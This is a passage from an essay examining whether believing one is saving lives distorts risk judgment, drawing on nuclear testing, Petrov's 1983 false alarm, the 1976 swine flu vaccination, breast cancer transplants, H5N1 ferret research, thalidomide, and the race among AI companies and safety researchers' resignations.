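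The neglect of fallout in earlier tests is harder to excuse. Scientists had tracked the fallout from Trinity over long distances, and from 1951 they mapped it downwind of many tests in Nevada. Wellerstein found that in the Marshall Islands they generally mapped only the small amount that drifted upwind. The first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, had a yield of 10.4 megatons and sent most of its fallout north over the sea, but nobody measured how far it went. The resulting map made the contamination look much more local than it was.

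The planners knew that fallout traveled far but failed to collect the data that would have shown how far, perhaps only because measuring it over the ocean was difficult and expensive. Their inadequate precautions left them without the evidence for a good estimate of the risk. The same can happen to a developer that, before releasing a new system, tests only for the failures that are cheap to detect.

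Some officials also played down the harm afterward. In a closed session of Congress, a representative joked that the islanders should have benefited because "they got a couple of good baths." Wellerstein also describes later reports that presented long-term medical monitoring as a benefit to the people being monitored. Investors in the Berlin experiment became more optimistic when a stranger would bear the loss, and the distance between Washington and Rongelap may have had a similar effect. But contempt for the islanders would explain the joke just as well, even if distance didn't change how the representative judged the danger.

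Kunkle and Ristvet, who worked for the Los Alamos laboratory and a defense agency, say the task force kept careful records partly to protect the government from what it called unwarranted legal claims. Their history relies mainly on those records, which are useful for establishing the chain of command and the sequence of events but less useful for finding out whether anyone doubted the plan and kept quiet.

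The people who ordered the test believed that a hydrogen bomb would help protect the country from the Soviet Union, which is something like salvation framing. The lithium error and the poor maps can be explained without it. It may have mattered more in the decision to go ahead in doubtful wind, but the expense of the operation, the waiting task force and the arms race would also have pushed the commanders to proceed.

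### The officer who doubted the alarm

Stanislav Petrov had far more reason than the commanders at Bikini to think that millions of lives depended on his next decision. On September 26, 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet command center that watched for American missile launches. Relations were tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Shortly after midnight, a satellite warning system indicated a missile launch from the United States, and then four more.

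Petrov's job was to evaluate the warning and inform his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, and investigators later traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, though it couldn't have detected missiles that early in their flight. He also said he had not been certain, and put his odds of being right at about fifty-fifty.

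A calculation like the one for the cancer screening test shows why his doubt was justified. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, that a real attack would always set off the alarm, and that a false alarm would occur on 1 night in 1,000. About 99 percent of alarms would then be false. Suppose also that every false alarm would show a handful of missiles, but only 1 real attack in 20 would begin that way. The chance that this alarm was real then falls to about 1 in 2,000. These figures are invented, and the first should probably be higher for such a tense month. But even if a real attack were a hundred times as likely, the chance that this alarm was false would still be about 95 percent.

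If Petrov really put the odds of an attack at fifty-fifty, he was too worried, yet he still made the right decision. Waiting for radar to confirm the attack would have delayed a response by several minutes, but the Soviet Union had missiles on submarines that could strike back later. Reporting an attack could have started a war that nobody could undo. Restraint can be the better choice even at fifty-fifty odds when acting wrongly would be much harder to reverse than waiting wrongly.

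It isn't clear that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. He could not order a launch. His superiors would have had to accept the warning, and the Soviet leadership would have had to decide to retaliate, probably after looking for confirmation. We can only guess how likely this was. Petrov thought his background had made a difference, because he was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, while many of his colleagues had learned mainly to follow orders. By his account, another officer on duty that night might have passed the warning on.

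Petrov's situation also differed from that of someone who builds a weapon or a powerful AI system. He had no invention to defend, no rival to beat that night and nothing to gain from believing the alarm. Feeling that everything depended on him could make him check the evidence without giving him a reason to want a particular answer, while founders and campaigners who feel the same responsibility often have such a reason.

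Other officers besides Petrov also showed restraint. In November 1979, data from a training exercise caused American warning computers to show a large Soviet attack, and officers established within minutes that the alarm was false. Petrov is famous because he was right and because he could plausibly say that the decision had been his. An officer who dismissed a real attack as a malfunction would be remembered very differently, and one who passed on a false alarm that his superiors then caught would probably not be remembered at all.

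## The record of medicine and virus research

Unlike Petrov, who correctly doubted an alarm, American health officials in 1976 believed one about a flu virus and set out to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that never came. Doctors have a better claim to be saving lives than weapons designers do, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of the doctors' mistakes in detail. The four questions about the weapons programs apply here too, as does the caution that most such cases are famous because of how they ended.

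### Another 1918

In February 1976, laboratories found a swine flu virus in soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus that had killed about 450,000 Americans in 1918 and 1919. One of about a dozen known patients had died. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that antibody tests pointed to more than 200 infections at the base, which would put the death rate far below one in a dozen. Nobody found a case in the surrounding communities. In 1976, David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which proposed the vaccination program, and Donald Millar helped run it.

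On March 24, 1976, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for money to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States" against swine flu. Vaccination began on October 1. By December 16, when officials suspended the program, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Swine flu had not come back, but some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and is occasionally fatal.

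*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reported 1,098 cases nationwide between October and January, 532 of them in people who had recently been vaccinated. Some of these people would have fallen ill anyway. The paper estimated the added risk for adults at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases in all.

Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in early 1977, asked two Harvard scholars, Neustadt and Fineberg, to draw lessons from the program. *The Swine Flu Affair* lists seven features of the decision, starting with specialists' overconfidence in "theories spun from meagre evidence." Others include experts' existing personal agendas, their zeal to make politicians do the right thing, and their habit of deciding more at once than they had to.

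### How 2 percent became a certainty

The experts were less confident in private than the program made them look. In the chapter *Sencer Decides*, Neustadt and Fineberg describe a meeting of the CDC's vaccine advisers on March 10. Most of the advisers seem to have put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but they didn't tell one another. None of them equated a pandemic with a repeat of 1918. An adviser who thought a pandemic had a 2 percent chance of happening, and a 2 percent chance of being that severe if it did, would have put the chance of another 1918 at 1 in 2,500.

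Three days later, Sencer finished a memo that described widespread swine flu as a "strong possibility." On March 15, after Sencer had briefed him, Health Secretary David Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976." Neustadt and Fineberg reproduce the note in the National Research Council's edition of *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They aren't sure whether Sencer had convinced Mathews, Mathews hadn't thought the claim through, or he was trying to impress the budget director.

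Sencer and Millar say that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that someone on Mathews's staff brought it up. That is hard to accept, because Sencer's memo opens with a list of facts, and the second is the comparison with 1918.

The advisers' private estimates may well have been reasonable. The judgment went wrong as each official passed it upward without a probability. Sencer and his superior Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to give one because they thought doing so was unscientific. When Mathews asked how likely a pandemic was, an official answered "unknown." Mathews took this to mean the chance was greater than zero, and he thought that was enough to require action.

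The lack of a probability estimate did more harm in July, after months without a new case. Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed, and Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists felt that the odds were dropping every week. But as Neustadt and Fineberg observe, a probability that is "unknown" can't fall, and Ford decided to continue.

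### When falling odds change the answer

A rough calculation shows what Ford might have learned from a number. Suppose that a pandemic would kill 50,000 Americans, that vaccinating everyone beforehand would save them all, and that storing the vaccine and using it only after another outbreak would save half as many. Neustadt and Fineberg, in *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, put the risk of dying from the side effect at about one in two million, which means 106 deaths among 213 million people.

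| Chance of a pandemic | Vaccinate everyone now | Store the vaccine until another outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | saves 1,000 on average, kills 106 | saves 500, kills 2 |
| 0.2% | saves 100 on average, kills 106 | saves 50, kills fewer than 1 |

Sencer's plan saves the most lives at 2 percent, but at 0.2 percent it kills slightly more people than it saves, and storing the vaccine is better. This comparison can't settle whether the program was a mistake, because the pandemic figures are invented and nobody knew about the side effect in March, but it suggests that the original decision was easier to defend than the failure to revisit it.

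Neustadt and Fineberg are more critical of the original decision. They think the government should have ordered the vaccine at once but made the injections depend on a second outbreak. CDC staff had rejected this idea because the vaccine takes two weeks to work, and air travelers could spread the flu across the country in that time. Skeptical state officials later claimed they could have vaccinated everyone within two months if the vaccine had been ready.

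On March 10, one adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead. He got no answer. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend making officials answer such a question before they begin, much as a scientist on the bomb project might have written down in advance what would make him leave.

### Heroes and other explanations

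Ford and Mathews said that very many lives were at stake. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer, Cooper, Mathews and Ford may all have seen themselves as heroes. They infer this from interviews, and none of the four seems to have described himself that way.

The advisers' reasoning fits the idea of a protected value better. Reuel Stallones, the dean of a public health school, summed up their position as "if we believe in preventive medicine we have no choice." He later explained it with a table of four boxes, which covered each combination of pandemic or no pandemic and program or no program. Only a pandemic without a program counted as harm. The table classed the actual outcome, a program without a pandemic, as harmless, so it did not account for side effects of the vaccine.

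Many other pressures favored action. Vaccine makers grew the virus in fertilized eggs and would soon have slaughtered the roosters needed to fertilize them. Cooper had grown up with his father's stories of mass burials in 1918. Two health officials had warned Sencer how it would look if people died after the government had made a vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator." One participant called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head" because the White House expected somebody to leak it if Ford said no.

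Electoral advantage is a weaker explanation. In *Ford Announces*, Neustadt and Fineberg report that aides told Ford he could not win politically, because people would blame him for sore arms if no pandemic came and for every death if one did. Ford also gathered well-known scientists, asked them for objections, and offered to meet privately in the Oval Office with anyone who had doubts. Nobody came forward, though one expert later regretted staying silent. Alexander wasn't there because nobody had suggested inviting him.

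Officials overstated the danger of the virus and gave too little thought to what could go wrong with the vaccine, and each error favored going ahead. People who wanted to be rescuers would make both errors, but so would people afraid of being blamed for doing nothing.

Sencer never accepted that he had been wrong. Thirty years later, he and Millar argued that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. But mass vaccination also puts lives at stake, and they acknowledged that every policy has risks as well as benefits.

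### Transplants for breast cancer

In the 1990s, oncologists treating advanced breast cancer had patients who would soon die without a better treatment, and many turned to high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant. Doctors removed some of a woman's bone marrow or blood stem cells, gave her enough chemotherapy to destroy the remaining marrow, and returned what they had saved so she could make blood cells again. They hoped that such a high dose would also destroy the cancer.

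The treatment had helped people with blood cancers, where the disease is in the marrow itself. Its use against breast cancer was based on different, untested reasoning, according to a passage quoted in Testing Treatments.

The early results still looked good. *High-dose therapy*, a report on a medical meeting in the mid-1990s, describes patients at Duke University whose cancer had spread and whose outlook was poor. The treatment killed 18 percent of them, but 20 percent were alive and free of disease after five years. The report calls these data "highly promising" and adds that randomized trials are needed.

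Only women whose tumors had already responded to ordinary chemotherapy went on to the transplant, which biased the results. Out of 100 women, for example, 10 might be free of disease after five years on ordinary treatment. If doctors choose the 40 who respond best, and these include 8 of the 10, then 20 percent of the chosen group will do well even if the transplant adds nothing. Only a trial that randomly assigns similar women to the two treatments can rule this out.

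Such trials took most of the decade, partly because women could get the transplant without joining one. Richard Rettig, who co-wrote a book on the episode, asks in Oncology News International's *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle* why a woman would enter a trial when her oncologist was already telling her the treatment was her best hope. By the end of the 1990s, four trials had found no benefit over standard treatment. Two others had reported a benefit, but auditors discovered that both were fraudulent. One of these had been the first randomized trial to support the treatment for advanced breast cancer, according to CancerNetwork's *Bezwoda 1985 Breast Cancer Transplant Study Fraudulent*.

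By then about 30,000 women had undergone the treatment. Its death rate had fallen, but *Testing Treatments* still puts it at up to 5 in 100, which would mean as many as 1,500 deaths.

Later reviews refined the result but did not vindicate the original claim. In *High-dose chemotherapy and autologous bone marrow or stem cell transplantation*, Farquhar, Marjoribanks and colleagues combined the trials in women whose cancer had spread. They found that the treatment delayed the cancer's return, but found no significant evidence that women lived longer. *High-Dose Chemotherapy & Stem Cell Transplant For Breast Cancer* (Weaver, 2020) reports better survival after 20 years among women with earlier-stage cancer that had reached more than nine lymph nodes. If that holds up, some women did benefit, though nobody could have known it when the treatment became popular.

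### A reasonable gamble on a false belief

Doctors and patients knew the treatment was dangerous, but they were wrong about its benefit. A woman who expects to live two more years with standard chemotherapy might believe that a transplant has an 18 percent chance of killing her at once, a 20 percent chance of letting her live 20 years, and otherwise makes no difference. She could sensibly accept, because on average the chance of a cure would add 3.6 years and the risk of immediate death would take away about four months. If the transplant cures nobody whom standard treatment would not have cured, she loses the four months on average and gains nothing.

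The doctors here were trying to save one patient at a time, and nobody claimed to be saving humanity. Patients often saw refusing treatment as giving up. In *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised*, a patient advocate recalls young women saying they wanted their children to know they had done everything they could. One transplant unit used that line in its marketing.

Money and publicity explain much of the rest. Health insurers first refused to pay because they considered the treatment experimental. Newspapers described insurers as denying mothers a lifesaving cure, patients sued, and governments required insurers to pay. California Healthline's *Bone-Marrow Studies Find No Clear Benefit* includes the complaint that lawmakers had unintentionally delayed the research by requiring coverage. Rettig stresses that oncologists had endorsed the treatment before anyone examined it thoroughly, and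 that those early decisions shaped what happened for years.

The transplants show that the feeling of saving someone can spread a false belief even when only one life is at stake at a time. Confidence can also prevent a false belief from being corrected. Doctors who were sure that the treatment worked offered it outside trials, which delayed the evidence that it didn't.

### Bird flu that spreads between ferrets

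Some virologists have made viruses more dangerous to prevent a pandemic. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely passed from person to person. Fouchier's team altered a few of the virus's genes and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread without contact. Kawaoka's team put an altered H5N1 gene into the virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic.

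The researchers gave three main reasons for the work. It showed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which some scientists had doubted. It identified mutations that health workers could look for in birds. And it would let laboratories test vaccines and drugs before such a virus appeared in nature.

Critics answered that a laboratory accident, or somebody who copied the published method, could start the pandemic the work was supposed to prevent. They also doubted that anyone collected and sequenced bird viruses fast enough to use a list of mutations, and noted that the viruses might evolve in nature through different mutations. Both sides thought that millions of lives could depend on the decision, so the size of the stakes can't explain their disagreement.

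In December 2011, an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two flu papers. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in their work in January 2012 and later extended it to a year. The board changed its mind in March after seeing revised papers and new information, including that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Both papers were published by June.

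In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible. It ended the pause in December 2017 and began to review such projects one by one.

During the pause, the two sides estimated the danger. Using past accident rates in high-security laboratories, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic, with an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier took into account the precautions in his own laboratory and estimated that a pandemic would occur less than once in billions of years.

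The actual risk may well be lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby thought, because they used records from many laboratories, some less careful. But Fouchier's figure can't be the whole risk because, as with Compton's three in a million, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is much larger than the risk he calculated.

Even at the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, the research must save many lives to offset the deaths it is expected to cause. Suppose that a natural H5N1 pandemic has a 1 percent chance of starting in a given year and would kill 20 million people, and that a year of research in one laboratory would prevent 1 percent of those deaths. The research would then save 2,000 lives on average, the same number it would take at the lower estimate. At the higher estimate, it would cause 700 times as many deaths as it prevented.

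### The ban of 2026

An executive order of May 2025 required the government to write stricter rules for such work, usually known as gain-of-function research. Officials missed their deadline. Reason (2025) quotes a disappointed critic of the research, the geneticist Bryce Nickels, who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and saw no practical reason for the delay. The new policy came out on July 28, 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls it the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research.

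The new U.S. policy on high-risk life sciences research replaces rules built around a short list of pathogens with an assessment of what a project could lead to, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists outcomes that count as making an agent more dangerous, including higher transmissibility and a change in the species it infects. The ferret experiments aimed at both. The policy bars federal support, so it may not stop a laboratory that can find money elsewhere.

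Some infectious disease experts think the government has now overcorrected. They warn in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. If they are right, the people who die as a result will probably never know that an experiment could have helped them.

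No pandemic is known to have come from the altered ferret viruses, and no one has shown that the research prevented one, so we can't tell from the outcome whose judgment was better. The defenders had other motives, since they had grants and careers in the field and the papers made them famous. Critics had fewer such interests, though some gained influence by opposing the work.

### The reviewer who wanted evidence

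Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), prevented a disaster by withholding approval of a drug. In September 1960, soon after she joined the agency, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative already on sale in dozens of countries, which many pregnant women took for morning sickness.

The company expected approval of thalidomide to be a formality. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, an executive pursued Kelsey with phone calls, letters and visits, but she kept asking for better evidence because the application relied on anecdotes where it needed clinical data. The law of the time let a drug go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so thalidomide would have reached the market if she had done nothing.

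By 1962, doctors knew that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives the toll as more than 2,500 babies in Germany and 17 in the United States, where the company had handed out samples for testing. If American women had used the drug as freely as West Germans did, roughly 8,000 American babies would have been affected, because the United States had a larger population.

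Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects when she first refused to approve the drug. She later read that it could damage nerves in adults, which made her suspect that it might also harm a fetus. But her initial objection was simply that the company hadn't shown the drug to be safe, which is also the reason given in the FDA's own history. She didn't need to imagine thousands of lives depending on her to see that. It helped that her job was to judge a drug someone else was selling, so she had nothing to gain from believing in it.

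Kelsey's success was also partly luck, because the drug she held up turned out to be harmful. A reviewer who is just as demanding about a harmless drug delays a treatment that people need, and isn't remembered as a hero. So Kelsey's success shows that her standard was sensible, but not that it would be right for every drug.

### Deaths that nobody counts

Congress passed a law tightening drug approval in 1962, largely because of thalidomide, and the Los Angeles Times (2015) calls this law Kelsey's most lasting legacy. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to approve it before it could be sold. The Science History Institute's *The Woman Who ‘Turned Back a Plague of Old Testament Proportions’* (2024) raises the question of whether that legacy was entirely good.

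Critics of the FDA argue that it has become too cautious because the public notices when it approves a harmful drug but not when it delays a good one. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, and Congress demands to know who was responsible. When a good drug is delayed, people die of their disease, and their families seldom learn that a treatment was waiting for approval.

Suppose a new drug has a 95 percent chance of saving 1,000 people in the coming year and a 5 percent chance of killing 5,000 before anyone notices. On average, approving it would save 950 people and kill 250, a net gain of 700 lives. But a regulator who feels five times as bad about a death from an approved drug as about a death the drug would have prevented will count the 250 deaths as 1,250, more than the 950 saved, and reject the drug.

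She has judged the danger correctly. She refuses because of omission bias, and would refuse more firmly if her career depended on it. Better forecasts would not change her mind, since the refusal reflects her risk tolerance.

How much harm such caution does is disputed. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and he concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Others replied that the number had started to fall before the law and that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. The bone marrow transplants show what can happen without a strict reviewer. Rettig describes them as an unregulated kind of procedure, so no official could insist on a trial first.

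### Who took the risk and who could refuse

| Case | Who bore the risk | Who outside could refuse | What the rescuers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccine | mostly healthy people | insurers, until Congress stepped in | the CDC director lost his job |
| Transplants for breast cancer | very ill patients | insurers, until courts and lawmakers overruled them | income and prestige |
| H5N1 research | everyone, starting with laboratory staff | funders, for their own grants only | papers in leading journals |
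| Thalidomide | pregnant women and their children | Kelsey | a medal from President Kennedy |

Consent doesn't separate the good decisions from the bad ones. Women agreed to the transplants and people chose to have the flu vaccine, but both relied on what experts had told them about the benefits or the danger. Nobody asked the people who would have died in a pandemic whether they agreed to the H5N1 research.

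People respond to the rewards and blame they expect, so their incentives are hard to infer from what happened to them later. The swine flu program ended badly for Sencer, its main advocate, whom Califano dismissed in February 1977. In March 1976, however, Sencer had more reason to fear blame for leaving a vaccine unused than for using it. Kelsey got her medal in 1962, but for more than a year before that she got only pressure from the company. Fear of blame seems to have pushed vaccine officials to act and drug regulators to wait, depending on which mistake the public would notice. Someone who believes that billions of lives depend on their work could therefore err toward either acting or waiting, and we can't predict which from the belief alone.

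A person outside the rescue effort who could refuse, and whose refusal was binding, made the most difference. Insurers twice came close to filling this role. They would not cover the swine flu vaccine and at first would not pay for transplants, and both times the public saw them as profiteers obstructing efforts to save lives. At a hearing in June 1976, a congressman asked whether they were using the threat of a pandemic to blackmail the American people. Insurers had no special insight into flu or cancer, but their worries about lawsuits and costs gave them a reason to ask what would happen if the experts were wrong.

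Congress passed a law to settle the vaccine makers' liability in August 1976, after an outbreak of a new disease in Pennsylvania that reporters at first linked to swine flu. Of the four vaccine makers, Merrell had held out most firmly for protection against lawsuits. It had earlier pressed Kelsey to approve thalidomide, and its lawyers may have had that history in mind, though a warning from its insurer would have been reason enough.

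## The record of AI companies and of the movement around AI risk

No American law lets anyone keep a new AI model off the market until its maker proves it safe, as Frances Kelsey could with thalidomide. Much therefore depends on how well AI companies judge the danger themselves. Their leaders' words and actions are the most direct evidence on whether salvation framing distorts that judgment, but this evidence is hard to interpret because there are only a few leading companies, and they differ in many ways besides their sense of mission.

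### What the founders have said

Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." The line appears in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made public, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first."

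In another of the released emails, from September 2017, two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can.) They shared Musk's fear that the head of Google's DeepMind lab might create one, and told Musk that his own plan for OpenAI could let him become a dictator too. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project.

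DeepMind's founders wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. One of them, Shane Legg, put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Musk called AI "far more dangerous than nukes" before he founded his own AI company, xAI. In June 2025 he said he had joined in because AI was coming with or without him. He thought it would most likely be good for humanity, but if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen." Some of Rotblat's colleagues stayed at Los Alamos out of similar curiosity.

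In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, a hope that is personal for him. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

These men don't describe the danger as small, as we might expect if a sense of mission made them underestimate it, although their figures could still be too low. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests a different problem, that some executives repeat the arguments about extinction without really believing them. The supplement points out that in 2015 such talk could bring attention and tens of millions of dollars from donors who took the danger seriously. This suspicion is hard to test, because an executive who privately expects no disaster might run a company in much the same way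 as one who expects a disaster whatever he does.

### The argument for building it first

Altman's email gives a short version of the main argument, that dangerous AI is coming anyway, so it is better if careful people build it first. Amodei (2026) defends this more fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the danger depends on how developers train their models, test them and hold them back when something looks wrong, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He adds that a careful company can publish its methods, and that carefully built AI systems can help defend against carelessly built ones.

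Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top." It aims to make rivals more careful by example, and he stresses that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

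He also admits that although the strategy works better for a company that is ahead, being ahead speeds up the whole field. Whether a careful newcomer lowers the overall risk depends on how much it speeds up the others, as an invented example shows. Suppose the existing companies would build powerful AI with a 20 percent risk of disaster. A careful newcomer has a one-in-four chance of getting there first, and its version would carry a 10 percent risk. But the extra competition leaves everyone less time, which raises every company's risk by a fifth. The overall risk is then 21 percent, slightly higher than it would have been without the newcomer.

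| What the careful company does | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 20% |
| Joins, with no effect on anyone else | 17.5% |
| Joins and speeds up the field | 21% |
| Joins and speeds up the field, but rivals copy enough precautions to return to 20% | 18% |

The argument therefore depends on whether the careful company improves its rivals' conduct more than it speeds them up. There is some recent evidence that rivals copy it. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four outside groups. This is consistent with a race to the top, but Amodei mentions that a White House accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry, so OpenAI might have done it without Anthropic's example.

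There is better evidence that the argument has sped up AI development. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they didn't trust Google. In 2021, several OpenAI employees quit to found Anthropic, which, as Huamani notes, has long presented itself as the more responsible company. Musk then founded xAI. Each company gave the others another rival to fear, so the prediction that somebody else would build AI anyway has been partly self-fulfilling.

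If four AI companies each believe that they are the most careful, at least three are wrong, no matter how dangerous AI is. But the argument for building AI only requires a company to be more careful than whoever would take its place, and three of the four could be right about that.

### The case against it

Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make today's AI possible, rejects the argument. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) addresses the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He writes that each American company believes it must win because only it would use AI morally, and that all of them say the United States must stay ahead of China. In his view, no company and neither country is prepared to build such AI safely, so it matters less who gets there first. He also thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race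 enough, partly because it conflicts with their goal of releasing the next model.

In the example above, Bengio's view implies that the careful company's own risk is much closer to 20 percent than to 10. If it were 20 percent, joining would bring no benefit to offset the lost time unless rivals also became more careful.

Bengio says that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, and says he told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a way to prevent it. He changed his mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

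His account supports the idea that researchers underestimate dangers in their own work, but it doesn't show that believing billions of lives depend on them is the cause. He says he misjudged the danger when he was protecting work he loved. He took up the mission of averting a catastrophe only after he came to see the danger as greater. This is one man's memory of his own motives, but it suggests that love of the work can be enough to distort judgment.

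*Making Sense of the Death Race* compares AI developers with bridge engineers, who generally aim to keep the chance of serious structural failure over fifty years below 1 in 100,000. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe is at least 10,000 times higher than that limit. The supplement attributes his calm partly to scope neglect, also called quantity insensitivity, and partly to a professional culture in which people exchange such estimates in casual conversation.

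The bridge comparison is a fair criticism of the culture, but it leaves out what happens when someone refuses to build. If an engineer refuses to build an unsafe bridge, people usually go without one. Amodei thinks that if he refused to build the AI, somebody else would, and might make it more dangerous. Jones's and Bostrom's calculations also show that a person can accept a large risk without misjudging it. The bridge standard is a stronger argument against the industry as a whole, which could choose to wait, than against one company that can't stop the others.

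According to the supplement, many developers now justify their work by pointing to China, though OpenAI's founders didn't at the start. The scientists at Los Alamos similarly changed their justification from Germany to Japan. In both cases, the test is whether the new reason would have been enough to start the work.

### The people who left

Coxon's resignation made the dispute public. His posts had 169 million views within a week, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. According to the summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also said that researchers who could see the hazards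 continued because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Coxon and the men who stayed seem to agree that the danger is serious. They disagree about whether staying makes a catastrophe less likely, and whether a private company may take such a risk at all. Joe Benton, who worked under Hubinger at Anthropic, left shortly before Coxon did. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building but feel trapped in a race. Continuing may contribute to enormous harm, but less conscientious people may take their place if they stop.

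Coxon did describe one possible distortion. He told Axios that it sometimes felt as if there was "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. Overestimating the danger from rivals could be just as harmful as misjudging one's own system. Suppose the careful newcomer in the example judges its own system correctly but thinks its rivals carry a 40 percent risk when the true figure is 20. Even allowing for the lost time, it will calculate that joining lowers the overall risk from 40 to 39 percent, when joining actually raises it from 20 to 21. The Allies made a similar mistake when they overestimated how close Germany was to a bomb.

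Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared the pressure would eventually make it do so. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he criticized just as harshly, so his warning could cost him money.

David Robinson, who led safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thinks the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures," and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

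Robinson mainly criticizes his colleagues' precautions. He doesn't accuse them of believing that AI is harmless, and he calls them smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Trial and error works well when each failure is small enough to learn from, and most software companies never need another method. A nuclear plant can't rely on it because the first serious failure may do irreparable harm. A team could know this and still use trial and error because it has always worked.

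People who resign in public are not a random sample of AI staff. *Scientists and Insiders Counter the AI Doom Warnings* (Linford, 2026) cites a BBC report in which people at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind called the warnings of extinction vague. Resignations can also change the average opinion among the staff who remain. Suppose 40 of 100 employees put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and the other 60 put it at 5 percent, for an average of 11 percent. If half of the worried group follows Bengio's advice and leaves, the average falls to just under 9 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Someone reading a later survey could mistake this drop for growing complacency.

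### Whether a bigger mission means fewer precautions

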